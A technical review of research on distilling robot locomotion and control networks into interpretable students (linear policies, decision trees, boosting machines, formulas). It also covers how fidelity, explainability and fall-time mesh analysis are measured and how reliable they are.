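A linear student is the easiest to write down. Kohler and colleagues print one for Mountain Car, the valley task that Deproost and colleagues also used. It calculates three scores from the car's position x and velocity v:

push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

no push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630

push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, it pushes left if it is already rolling left faster than about 0.009, and right at nearly all other speeds. The policy therefore pushes roughly in the direction the car is already moving, which is how the car gains momentum. This has to be worked out from the numbers, but with two inputs that takes only a few minutes.

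Most networks are too complicated for a linear student to copy in full, so it helps to choose which parts to copy. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) makes this choice using the *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse action a is than the teacher's usual behaviour in state s. The algorithm trains the student to choose actions with a high advantage while keeping its action probabilities close to the teacher's. VIPER's weights distinguish important states from unimportant ones, whereas the advantage also distinguishes harmful errors from harmless ones within a state. Unlike DAgger, the algorithm works from a fixed set of recorded runs, so it doesn't have to query the teacher again.

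They tested it on a pendulum with 100 possible actions, several of which produced almost the same force. Behavioural cloning penalises a student for choosing a different action from the teacher's even if the force is the same. Adding the advantage raised the average return and made it more consistent. On a version of Mountain Car with 50 actions, cloning alone was good enough. The third test was a financial trading task, where the linear student showed that the teacher had learned to buy if the buyers' orders at the best price were larger than the sellers', and to sell if they were smaller.

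Dispoto and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the student's return, but it is very loose. It subtracts the squared difference between the two policies, multiplied by γ/(2(1 − γ)³), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this multiplier is 495,000, while the highest possible return is 100. The limit is therefore uninformative unless the two policies' action probabilities differ by less than about 0.014 in every state.

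None of these tasks is close to walking. The pendulum and the car each need only one force, which the algorithm selects from a list. With 12 motors and ten settings for each, the list would have 10¹² entries. Dispoto and colleagues leave continuous actions for future work.

Mania and colleagues showed that linear policies can make simulated robots walk, but they found theirs by searching directly for a high return. The linear policy that best imitates a particular network's actions may not make the robot walk.

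### Four gaits of a quadruped

The most detailed attempt to distil a legged robot's networks is *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion* by Acero and Li (2024). They used a simulated Unitree A1, a dog-sized, four-legged robot with three motors per leg. They trained separate teacher networks for walking, trotting, pacing and bounding. A trot moves diagonally opposite legs together, a pace moves the two legs on the same side together, and a bound alternates between the front and hind pairs. They trained each teacher for about 205 hours of simulated time.

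The policy sets a target angle for each joint fifty times a second, and a simple feedback controller turns the targets into torques. The policy's inputs include the joints' angles and velocities, the height of each foot, the commanded speed and the previous action. They also include the state of a *reward machine*, a small set of logical rules that tracks progress through the gait and determines what the robot earns a reward for next. So Acero and Li's student policies receive a readable description of the gait's phase as an input, while Yasui and colleagues had to extract one from recorded motion for their cheetah.

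Plain DAgger gave unstable gaits, so Acero and Li had the teacher and the student take turns choosing actions. At first the teacher chose every action, then every second one, then every third, and by the end only every eighth, so the robot's motion changed gradually from the teacher's to the student's. For each gait, this took 30 runs of 1,000 readings, or ten minutes of simulated time. They suspect that plain DAgger might also have worked with many more runs.

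They trained three kinds of student for every gait. A *gradient boosting machine* (GBM) adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it:

a = γ₁h₁(s) + γ₂h₂(s) + … + γ_M h_M(s)

Here hₘ is one small tree and γₘ is its weight. A person can read any single tree, but not the sum. With 100 trees per joint, a common default, twelve joints would need 1,200 trees. A person can still read a summary, such as a ranking of the inputs or a plot of how the action changes on average with one input.

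An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a sum of curves, one for each input, like the models that Yasui and colleagues fitted to each phase of their cheetah's gait. Acero and Li's version can also include terms for pairs of inputs:

a = b + Σ fᵢ(sᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Each fᵢⱼ is a map with two axes. Plotting all the curves and maps shows everything the student can do. One can also list exactly how much each term contributed to any single action.

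The third kind of student is a formula found by *symbolic regression*. A program starts with random expressions that combine the inputs using addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares, cubes, sines and hyperbolic tangents. It then repeatedly alters and combines the expressions that fit best. Acero and Li's formulas have up to 90 terms, although in principle this method gives the most compact description.

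The table shows R², the share of the variation in the teacher's actions that each student reproduced in states set aside for testing:

| Student | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBM | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| EBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Formula | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

When the students controlled the robot alone, the GBMs and EBMs kept it moving steadily to the end of every test run. Several achieved higher returns than their teachers. The GBM's return was more than 10 per cent higher for the walk, and both models' returns were about 3 per cent higher for the trot, 2 per cent for the pace and nearly 7 per cent for the bound. Acero and Li attribute this mostly to the students following the commanded speeds more closely. The averages come from 26 simulated robots, so the smallest gains may be due to chance, but distillation evidently did little or no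 harm to these students' performance.

None of the formulas kept the robot going on their own for more than a couple of gait cycles. They did well when the teacher supplied every second action, and even outperformed the teacher in the pace and bound. Their returns dropped quickly once the teacher supplied fewer than one action in six for the walk and trot, or fewer than one in four for the pace and bound. At 50 actions a second, these limits are one correction every 0.12 and 0.08 seconds, which gives an idea of how quickly errors build up in a legged robot when its controller is only roughly right. Acero and Li think a longer search might find better formulas.

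The weakest of Yasui and colleagues' cheetah models fit their network no better than these formulas fit their own network. So those models may not be able to make the cheetah run, although the robots and the actions differ too much for a firm conclusion.

Acero and Li believe they were the first to show that interpretable models can serve as policies for robot locomotion. Bastani and colleagues' cheetah tree and Mania and colleagues' matrices are earlier examples, but those controlled generic simulated bodies. Acero and Li used the A1, a commercial robot, though they also tested only in simulation.

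### Which measurements matter

Acero and Li ranked the GBM's inputs in two ways. The first method sums each input's contribution to the trees' branching. The second randomly shuffles one input's recorded values and measures how much worse the predictions become. The two rankings usually had the same most important input but differed further down.

For most joints and gaits, the most important input was the previous action of the same joint or another joint. The next most important were the reward machine's state, the time it had spent in that state and, for the thighs, the commanded forward speed. In the pace gait, however, foot height was among the most important inputs for the hips and thighs.

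The previous action is prominent partly because a joint's target changes only a little in a fiftieth of a second, so a student can predict the next target fairly well by repeating the last one. This probably also helps to explain the very high R² values. An engineer cannot tell from the previous action's prominence how the robot responds when it stumbles, because that depends on the inputs lower in the ranking.

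The EBM can also be read from its curves and maps. In the trot, one term in the target for the front left hip depends on the previous target and current angle of the hind right thigh. This term is close to zero unless the two have opposite signs. It is positive if the target was positive and the angle negative, and negative in the reverse case. Opposite signs could mean that the thigh has not yet caught up with its target. If so, the hip is compensating for a delay in the diagonally opposite leg, its partner in the trot. Acero and Li describe the pattern but do not offer this interpretation. Testing it would require holding the thigh back in simulation.

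The EBM's most important inputs differed from the GBM's, even though both copied the same teacher almost perfectly. A student can get the same information from either of two closely related inputs, such as a joint's target and its angle. The rankings therefore show what each student relies on, and the teacher network may not rely on the same measurements.

A ranking over a whole gait can also hide an input that matters only briefly, a criticism Yasui and colleagues make of Acero and Li's approach. An average over the whole run would have diluted the brief influence of the cheetah's pitching speed at the fork in its gait. The separate models that Yasui and colleagues built for each phase show the important inputs changing. As the front leg lands, its thigh angle becomes important and the policy mainly adjusts the front foot. Shortly afterwards, the front foot's torque depends mostly on the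 pitching speed and the speed of the rear thigh, presumably to stop the body from tipping over. The criticism applies less to the EBM's individual terms, because Acero and Li's inputs include the phase, which a pair term can combine with another input.

### Copies with a physical meaning

All these students describe the teacher in terms of its inputs. In *Decoding Motor Skills of AI and Human Policies*, Yuan, McGreavy and colleagues instead looked for a physical principle that would reproduce a network's behaviour. Their teacher, trained in simulation, keeps NASA's 129 kg humanoid Valkyrie on its feet after a push. Depending on the strength of the push, the robot shifts its weight at the ankles, bends at the hips, rises onto its toes or takes a step.

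The student treats the robot as a single point mass at its centre of mass and plans the smoothest possible return to rest. Smoothness here means little *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. If x(t) is the position of the centre of mass, the student minimises

½ ∫ (d³x/dt³)² dt

from the present moment to a final time t_f, within limits on position, speed and acceleration. It then repeats the calculation from the robot's new state. Where the limits play no part, the solution is a polynomial of degree five, and its six coefficients follow from the position, velocity and acceleration at the start and the end. The final velocity and acceleration are zero. A separate program chooses the final position, which may require a step, so the main thing left to learn from the network is t_f. Yuan and colleagues fitted it as a simple function of how far the push had displaced the robot.

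Across 2,000 simulated pushes, the student's path for the centre of mass matched the network's with an average R² of 0.95 horizontally and 0.91 vertically. Other combinations of physical model and controller, including an inverted pendulum, fitted less well. After a push, the student brings the centre of mass to rest as smoothly as possible, in a time that depends on how far it has moved. The same principle also described how people recover from a push.

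This explanation is much shorter than a tree with a thousand leaves, but it covers less. It describes the path of one point and leaves the joint torques to a separate controller. Any two smooth curves that start and end in similar places will also look somewhat alike, whatever produced them. The task is recovering balance, after which the robot stands still, whereas a walking robot has to keep moving.

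*Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) turns part of a learned policy into hardware. It records the torque and angle of each joint while the network controls the robot, then finds, for each joint, the torque-angle curve that would save the motor the most energy. A spring-like element at the joint can supply this torque, and the motor provides the rest. The curve is easy to read, but it captures only the part of the policy that depends on the joint's own angle. On complex terrain, a joint needs different torques at the same angle at different times, so one good curve is hard to find.

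Designers can also make part of a controller readable from the start. In *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), one network sets a repeating wave for every joint, and a second network adjusts the waves' size, timing and frequency as the robot moves. An engineer can inspect the planned waves, much like the curves of a hybrid zero dynamics controller, but a network still computes the corrections. The study also found that in an ordinary network that sets joint targets directly, the strongest internal rhythms were close to the frequency at which the feet rise and fall, and to twice that frequency. A readable rhythm may therefore describe part of what such networks compute fairly well.

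### Combining a readable student with a mesh

A tree or an EBM shows which measurements led to an action, while a mesh shows what happens after it. After a fall, an investigator could use Acero and Li's EBM to find which inputs moved the front left hip at a given moment and by how much. The EBM could not show whether the robot might still have recovered at that moment, or how often such falls would happen.

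Even a very simple student can be unstable. Bastani and colleagues trained a decision tree to balance a pole without letting the cart move away. The tree earned the maximum return, but neither it nor its teacher was stable, meaning able to bring the pole back to rest, because the reward only required the pole not to fall too far. To get a provably stable tree, they had to switch to a teacher from classical control theory and put a linear law in each leaf. The proof covers a small region around the upright position and uses a polynomial approximation of the physics. A walking robot's foot impacts make such approximations much harder to use.

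Building a mesh requires only a simulator, so one could be built for a distilled student just as Talele and Byl did for their networks. For Acero and Li's students, each mesh point would have to include the previous action and the reward machine's state as well as the robot's posture and speed, because the next action depends on all of them. This adds at least a dozen numbers to each point. The mesh might not grow much if these numbers vary closely with the robot's motion, as they probably do in a regular gait, but someone would have to build it to find out.

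## How are fidelity and explainability measured, and must one be traded for the other?

Acero and Li's formulas reproduced most of the variation in their teachers' actions but could not keep the robot going on their own. Whether a student is a faithful copy depends on whether one compares actions, return, falls or gait. Researchers mostly report actions and return, which are the easiest to measure.

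### Measures of fidelity

The *action error* is the average squared difference between the student's action π̂(s) and the teacher's action π(s) over n recorded states:

E = (1/n) Σ ‖π̂(sᵢ) − π(sᵢ)‖²

If the policies choose from a short list of actions, one can instead measure the share of states in which they choose the same action. Both measures depend on whether the states come from the teacher's runs or the student's.

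The *return ratio* is the student's return divided by the teacher's. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues point out in *ORCAID* (2026) that it should be close to 1. A student with a ratio of 2 would outperform its teacher, but it would be a poor guide to how the teacher moves.

The *fall rate* is the share of runs that end in a fall under a given disturbance profile. The mean first-passage time (MFPT) also measures how prone the walker is to falling, as the average number of steps it takes before a fall.

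*Gait agreement* is how closely the motions themselves match, for example in the order of foot contacts, stride length or the path of the centre of mass. For a chaotic gait, one has to compare averages or phases instead of individual moments. Yasui and colleagues extracted phase graphs, and two cheetahs whose graphs of this kind had similar transitions would be running in much the same way.

### Smaller errors, earlier falls

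The two-state robot from the MFPT calculation, which falls only if a push comes while it is stumbling, shows how these measures can give conflicting results. When its teacher controls it, the robot is steady in 90.8 per cent of steps. Suppose torque errors of up to 4 newton-metres are harmless, but a larger error while stumbling raises the chance of a fall in that step from 10 to 50 per cent.

| | Student X | Student Y |
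|---|---|---|
| Error when steady (newton-metres) | 1 | 3 |
| Error when stumbling (newton-metres) | 6 | 3 |
| Average error on the teacher's states | 1.46 | 3 |
| Average squared error | 4.2 | 9 |
| Expected steps from a steady start | 22 | 110 |

Student Y lasts as long as the teacher. For student X, the equations are m_A = 1 + 0.9m_A + 0.1m_B and m_B = 1 + 0.5m_A, which give m_A = 22. Student X has about half the average error of student Y but falls in a fifth of the time, because its large errors occur in the few states where they can cause a fall. A test without pushes would not reveal the problem, because neither student would stumble. Both would walk as long as the teacher, and X would look like the better copy.

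Something similar happens with real students. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues distilled networks for nine simulated tasks into four readable forms. Their own method, ORCAID, builds a tree whose branches compare weighted sums of measurements with a threshold and whose leaves each contain a linear formula. They compared it with an ordinary decision tree; Cubist, which produces a list of rules that each have a linear formula; and RuleFit, which uses one linear formula with yes-or-no rules as extra inputs. The table shows the results for the one-legged Hopper, averaged over nine students of each kind. Size is roughly the count of numbers and conditions in the controller.

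| Student | Size | Action error | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAID | 720 | 0.051 | 89% |
| Decision tree | 4,238 | 0.056 | 17% |
| Cubist | 850 | 0.046 | 86% |
| RuleFit | 287 | 0.077 | 85% |

The decision tree had a smaller action error than RuleFit but achieved only a fifth as much return, possibly because each of its leaves holds a fixed action. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, a single Cubist rule matched the network's return. Adding a second rule cut the action error by about a third, but the return dropped to 63 per cent of the network's.

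Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, found the same kind of disagreement in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. A decision tree chose the same action as one network in 78 per cent of states, and a logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum, did so in 73 per cent. Yet the tree earned 46 per cent of the network's return and the regression earned 198 per cent. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense for choosing a controller, but the regression is a doubtful explanation of the network, since it chose a different action in more than a quarter of states and earned nearly twice the network's return.

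Theory links action error to return only loosely. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) proves that a student that disagrees with its teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits loses at most

2R_max ε/(1 − γ)²

of the return, where R_max is the largest reward in one time step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, disagreement in 1 per cent of states already makes this limit as large as the greatest possible difference between any two policies. The square in the formula is unavoidable, in general, for a limit based only on how often the two disagree.

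For continuous actions, *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a bound based on the distance between the two policies' actions. The bound assumes that the physics, reward and policies all change smoothly with the state. A foot striking the ground breaks this assumption, or makes the bound very loose if the simulator softens contact.

One remedy is to weight the errors. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) multiplies each squared error by a function of the return that followed the action, so that the student focuses on copying the teacher's most valuable actions. A weight that rises with the return would be unsuitable for a walking robot, because it would be lowest in the states just before a fall. The weight should instead depend on how much a mistake would reduce the return, as in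 VIPER.

### Measures of explainability

The simplest measure of explainability is size, meaning the number of leaves in a tree, terms in a formula or points in a mesh. For the valley task Mountain Car, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues obtained a controller of size 16 that performed as well as the network. Its two rules use the formulas 0.8x + 0.4 and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the car's position and v its velocity.

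Size doesn't measure whether the reader understands the terms in an explanation. Qian and colleagues' tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A network computed that feature from the screen, and nobody knows what it represents, so a person can follow the tree without learning anything about the game. Ringer and Tokic, who measure their trees by the number of leaves, acknowledge that a larger tree with understandable measurements may be easier to read than a smaller one without them.

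Kohler and colleagues start from *simulatability*, a person's ability to work through the policy. They distinguish the effort of calculating one action from the effort of reading the whole policy, which for a deep tree is much greater. They estimate the first by how long a computer takes to calculate an action, and the second by the policy's size in bytes. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as plain Python code that performs one operation at a time, so that networks don't benefit from fast routines for multiplying matrices.

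On simple control tasks, trees were faster than networks, but networks could take up less space than trees with a similar number of parameters. Which is more readable therefore depends on what the reader wants to do. Kohler and colleagues note that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but they did not test the measures on people.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, measure the complexity of a network's explanation instead of a replacement's. They fit a small decision tree to each neuron to describe when it is active, and count the tree's paths, their length and the number of different symbols the reader has to learn. An earlier study had linked such counts to people's response times and satisfaction. In locomotion tasks, an ordinary network averaged 5.7 paths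 per neuron, and a sparsely wired design called a neural circuit policy averaged 3.9. In a simulated HalfCheetah, one neuron followed the gait cycle and another was most active when the gait was in danger, for instance when a foot landed too early.

Another measure is whether a computer can verify a property of the policy. Kohler and colleagues tested this with 500 random questions per task about whether any state in a given region leads to an action in a given range. For small networks, the time needed to prove that no such state exists rose steeply with network size. By contrast, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents trees whose verification time grows only in proportion to their size. These checks cover only the policy's mapping from states to actions, so proving that a robot will not fall also requires a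 model of its physics.

A mesh does well on some of these measures and badly on others. Talele and Byl's largest mesh has 20,660 points and about 434,000 transitions, one from each point for each of 20 pushes and for no push. Reading one transition per second would take five days without a break, but a computer can find the MFPT of every point by solving one set of equations. The linear hopper policy has only 33 weights, so it is short enough to read, but the weights don't show how long the hopper would last. Readability and ease of analysis are therefore separate properties, and Gillen and Byl's proposed mesh is meant to have both.

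### What user studies have found

Most user studies give people a policy and a state and ask what the policy will do. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an early study of this kind, in which 15 participants each worked through five states with a decision tree, a list of rules and a very simple network. In a later study by Paleja and colleagues, 34 people rated trees as easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks.

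The best format depends on the reader. In an online study reported in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people with little computer science experience predicted about one more action correctly from a written description than from a decision tree. More experienced people did better with programs. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to predict the choices of their Ms. Pac-Man tree but tested no other kind of policy, so their results do not show how trees compare with alternatives.

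In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man players, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people a moment from the game with an explanation of what one player was doing, and asked which goal that player had. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

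| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the player in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Picture highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Participants were often overconfident, and their self-rated understanding of an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. This weakens any evidence that rests on ratings, including part of Paleja and colleagues' result. It also casts doubt on Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' substitute, in which six language models scored the policies for readability. The models generally scored ORCAID's short lists of rules higher than long trees, but nobody has checked whether people agree or whether the lists help them understand the robot better.

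The two explanations that showed what would happen next did better than the two about the next action. This is mildly encouraging for meshes, which also show what happens next, but none of these studies tested a mesh or involved a walking robot.

### The case for a trade-off

The basic argument that readability must cost performance is short. Let Π be the set of all policies that a large network can represent, and Πₛ the readable ones among them. If J is the expected return, then

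max J over Πₛ ≤ max J over Π

because the larger set contains every policy in the smaller one. The best readable policy can equal the best network but never beat it.

How far a readable student falls short depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues tested which features of a task predict how simple its good policies are. The number of values in the state was by far the best predictor of how long a policy takes to calculate an action, and also the best predictor of its size. None of their readable students solved the video game Seaquest, whose state has 180 values. Walking robots have fewer state values, but their controllers must output several continuous torques at once.

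### The case against

The inequality allows the two sides to be equal, and on simple tasks they seem to be. *BASIL* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to find short lists of rules for balancing a pole, driving out of a valley and swinging up a two-link pendulum. They matched or exceeded deep networks, and the paper rejects the idea of a fundamental trade-off. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, reduced a network that balances a pole on a cart to the sign of one expression:

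−0.193x − 0.523ẋ − θ − θ̇ + 0.0014

Here x is the cart's position, θ the pole's angle, and a dot marks a velocity. The policy performed about as well as the network. Its last two variables have equal weights and add up to the "pole urgency" that Al-Tamari and Kadour gave their tree, with K = 1.

Training also rarely finds the best possible network, so a readable policy can beat the network it came from. Ringer and Tokic's tree for LunarLander averaged 233 points, while the network it came from averaged 149. They suggest that the network had adapted too closely to its training and the simpler tree generalised better.

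The strongest objection to a necessary trade-off is that a readable policy may do badly because its form does not suit the task, and that another equally readable form may do well. On the Hopper, an ordinary decision tree of size 4,238 kept 17 per cent of the return of the teacher network, which has about 126,000 weights. ORCAID kept 89 per cent with a tree a sixth of the size. The smaller tree is not six times easier to read, since each of its branches can combine many measurements, but the comparison shows how much of the lost return came from a poor choice of form. Hybrid zero dynamics fits the structure to the problem more thoroughly.

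Copying also causes some of the loss. Paleja and colleagues train their trees directly by reinforcement learning and keep them readable throughout training. Earlier methods trained trees with gradual splits and converted these to yes-or-no splits afterwards, which changed the policy and could lower its return. On six continuous-control tasks, four of them about driving, the directly trained trees matched or outperformed the alternatives, by up to 33 per cent in the driving tasks, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks.

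### Evidence from a hopper and a cheetah

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' results allow a controlled test on legged robots, because they built the same kind of student at several sizes:

| Levels in tree | Hopper: size | Hopper: return kept | Hopper: action error | HalfCheetah: size | HalfCheetah: return kept | HalfCheetah: action error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72% | 0.080 | 101 | 18% | 0.093 |
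| 2 | 100 | 74% | 0.069 | 219 | 32% | 0.082 |
| 3 | 300 | 83% | 0.059 | 478 | 50% | 0.072 |
| 4 | 700 | 90% | 0.051 | 1,011 | 60% | 0.063 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 88% | 0.044 | 2,019 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 89% | 0.041 | 3,215 | 84% | 0.051 |

(Their summary gives 78 per cent for the largest cheetah tree.)

For the cheetah, each additional level raised the return, so making the student easier to read lowered its performance over the whole range. For the Hopper, the return stopped rising at a size of about 700, and a larger student would have been harder to read without performing better. The Hopper's action error kept falling beyond that size, so an engineer who wants to know what the network does in each state would have to accept a longer description, although one who only needs a good controller could stop at four levels.

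Kohler and colleagues report that making a policy more readable does not necessarily reduce its return and can sometimes increase it. The form of policy that offered the best compromise varied by task. It was a small network for LunarLander and a tree for the video game Pong. They also cite a relatively readable policy that solved HalfCheetah, but they count a return of 3,000 as solving it, and the network that Ringer and Tokic distilled earned 8,898. Whether there is a trade-off can therefore depend on whether the readable policy has to match the network or only solve the task.

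Mania and colleagues' matrices show that very simple policies can reach high returns on such robots, so part of the cheetah's loss may come from imitating a particular network. All of these results also come from runs without pushes, so the returns don't measure how well a student recovers from them. As the two-state example shows, a student that keeps 90 per cent of the return on flat ground may have lost much more than 10 per cent of its teacher's ability to recover.

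### Leaving the network in control

A readable description lowers the robot's return only if it replaces the network. Talele and Byl's meshes and Wang and colleagues' descriptions of neurons leave the network in control, so the robot walks as before. The descriptions lose accuracy instead, and Paleja and colleagues warn that explanations of this kind may fail to capture how a model decides. A wrong explanation may be more dangerous than a weak controller, because it is harder to notice than a robot that walks badly.

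A finer mesh is more accurate but harder to survey. This trade-off is milder than it is for a readable controller, because a computer does most of the analysis of a mesh and a person needs to see only the results, such as the states from which most falls begin.

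## How reliable is mesh analysis, and does it extend to current robots?

The simplest way to check a mesh's prediction is to simulate the robot walking until it falls, many times, and average the results. Talele and Byl did not report such a check for their biped, but Gillen and Byl did for their one-legged hopper. Their largest mesh predicted a mean first passage time (MFPT) of 110.2 hops. Over 2,500 simulated runs, the hopper lasted 85 hops on average, with a standard deviation of 80.

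Chance does not explain the 25-hop gap, because the average of 2,500 such runs has a standard error of 80/√2,500, or 1.6 hops. The mesh overestimated the hopper's durability by about 30 per cent, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. The prediction moved towards the simulated average as Gillen and Byl enlarged the mesh, so the mesh's coarseness probably causes part of the gap. The pushes may cause another part, because the mesh used a fixed sample of 100 pushes while the runs drew a new push at every hop.

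The mesh method also assumes that a robot in its usual gait has the same chance of falling at each step, and this fitted the hopper well. With a constant chance and a mean of 85 hops before a fall, the standard deviation should be about 84.5, close to the observed 80. The mesh's error was in the size of that chance, which it put at 0.9 per cent per hop instead of 1.2.

Saglam's meshes of bipeds under hybrid zero dynamics (HZD) came within 3.5 per cent of direct simulation. Those bipeds were easier to mesh because their controllers kept their states near a two-dimensional surface and a single number, the slope, described each disturbance. The hopper's learned policy was a matrix, so neither check tested a neural network.

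### Where the errors come from

Merging nearby states can make a robot look either safer or more fragile than it is. Suppose a robot falls when its lean is off by at least 0.3 units, each push adds 0.04 to that error, and pushes come too quickly for the policy to correct them. The robot falls after eight pushes. In a mesh whose points are 0.1 apart, rounding returns the error to zero after every push, so the robot never falls. If each push added 0.06, rounding would increase each push to 0.1, and the robot would fall after three pushes in the mesh but five in reality.

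A chaotic gait makes this worse because it amplifies the small differences between states that share a mesh point. An engineer could simulate several states from each region and record how often each outcome occurs, but this would require several times as many simulations.

The list of pushes is another weak point. If a dangerous kind of push makes up 1 per cent of all pushes, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of that kind is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Gillen and Byl's two random sets of 100 pushes gave meshes of equal size. This suggests that the sets were large enough to map where the hopper goes, but it does not show that they included every rare push that makes it fall.

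An error of 30 per cent matters little when one policy lasts 32 cycles and another lasts 10,467. Estimates for very robust walkers are less certain. Talele and Byl's biped had an MFPT of about 958,000 cycles, or roughly one fall per million cycles, when the pushes did not include the most dangerous early ones. If the mesh missed paths that caused one more fall per million cycles, the true MFPT would be about half as large.

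Talele and Byl found an infinite MFPT under forward pushes of 600 newtons alone, but this means only that the mesh contains no path to a fall. It does not rule out a fall after a push of 610 newtons, after a push at a moment not on the list, or along a path that rounding has removed. Direct simulation can't confirm an infinite value either. Three million cycles without a fall would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the MFPT is at least about a million.

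Neither method detects errors in the simulator, because both use it. Talele and Byl's simulator softens foot contact, and they set the friction coefficient to 0.5 and the joint damping to zero. Small differences from such assumptions can have large effects. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Legged Locomotion Using Unscented Transformation* (Er and Ankaralı, 2022) mentions the robot MARLO, which walked in the laboratory but fell after a few steps outdoors because the path sloped slightly.

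A torso that is heavier than expected stays heavy, so an engineer cannot sample a new value for an uncertain mass or friction coefficient at every step, as one can for a push. The engineer would have to build a separate mesh for each plausible combination of values, or include the values in the state. Five masses and five friction coefficients would require 25 separate meshes.

### The cost of counting falls

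A mesh saves the most simulation when falls are rare. The standard deviation of the number of steps before a fall is about equal to the mean, so observing 100 falls gives the MFPT to within about 10 per cent. Talele and Byl's mesh for 20 kinds of push has 20,660 points, and each point needs 21 simulated cycles, one for each push and one without a push. The table compares the time this takes with the time needed to count falls directly, using their figure of about half a second per cycle.

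| | Simulated cycles | Simulated time | Computing time at 340,000 readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 falls at an MFPT of 958,000 cycles | 96 million | 1.5 years | 4.9 hours |
| 100 falls at an MFPT of 4,900 cycles | 490,000 | 2.8 days | 90 seconds |
| The whole mesh | 434,000 | 2.5 days | 80 seconds |

For the more robust case, the mesh needs about 220 times fewer cycles than counting falls. The same policy has an MFPT of 4,900 cycles when the early pushes are included, and the two methods then need about the same number of cycles. If the robot falls more often than about once in 4,300 cycles, and the engineer cares about only one disturbance profile, counting falls takes fewer cycles and avoids meshing errors.

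The last column shows how much faster computers have made both methods. Er and Ankaralı report that simulating one step of a five-link biped took up to half a second in MATLAB, so a million steps took more than five days. Graphics processors now simulate thousands of robots at once. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) reports 340,000 control steps per second for the Unitree G1 humanoid with very simple collision models. The times in the table assume that Talele and Byl's biped, with its 125 readings per second, would run at that speed, and they leave out the time to evaluate the policy network.

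Such a test can be split among many simulated robots, so no single robot has to walk for 958,000 cycles. Ten thousand robots could each walk for about 9,600 cycles, or 80 minutes of simulated time, and the engineer would divide the total number of cycles by the number of falls. This works as long as the robots settle into their usual gait quickly. Building a mesh is slightly harder to spread over many processors, because the program finds new states only after simulating earlier ones.

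Speeds reported for other simulators are hard to compare. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which covers research on robot hands, cites 150,000 steps per second for the simulator Isaac Gym on one graphics processor, and over 900,000 frames per second for its successor, Isaac Lab, on eight processors. *Isaac Lab* (2025) divides the number of steps by the combined time for simulation and learning, but a test that only counts falls needs no learning.

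Five hours of computing is acceptable for most purposes, so simulation time is a weaker reason to build a mesh than it was in 2019, though still a good one for extremely robust walkers. Saglam's switching rule gave an expected walk of 1.8 billion steps, so simulating 100 falls would take about a year at the speed in the table, assuming half a second per step and the same control rate. A mesh also gives an MFPT for every state and every new disturbance profile without further simulation, while counting falls gives one figure for one profile.

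### What current policies add to the state

All the robots whose meshes Talele, Saglam, Gillen and Byl analysed for falls move in a vertical plane. A humanoid can also fall sideways and turn, and it has many more joints. How quickly a mesh grows as its threshold shrinks depends on how many dimensions the robot's motion fills under pushes. If a G1 humanoid's reachable states filled all 12 dimensions that Werner and colleagues chose for their model, halving the threshold would multiply the number of mesh points by 4,096, compared with about 9.5 for Talele and Byl's push-trained biped. Training that favours small meshes, as Gillen and Byl's did for the hopper, could help only if it also worked on humanoids.

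Current policies also receive more than the state of the body. The humanoid policy of Sun and colleagues, which controlled a robot on a 1.5 km outdoor walk, uses four recent depth images, ten recent readings of the body and the controller, and a speed command from a joystick. It also has a *long short-term memory* (LSTM), a set of numbers that the network updates at every reading and uses at the next. The policy sets targets for 25 joints 50 times a second.

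A Markov chain requires the present state to contain everything that affects the probabilities of the next state. Two humanoids may have the same posture and speed, but if one stumbled a second ago, their memories differ and they may move differently. A mesh of postures and speeds would treat them as the same state, so its transition probabilities would depend on how the robot got there. Each mesh point must also include the stored readings and the memory to restore the Markov property. A simulator can save and reload these numbers, so the procedure need not change.

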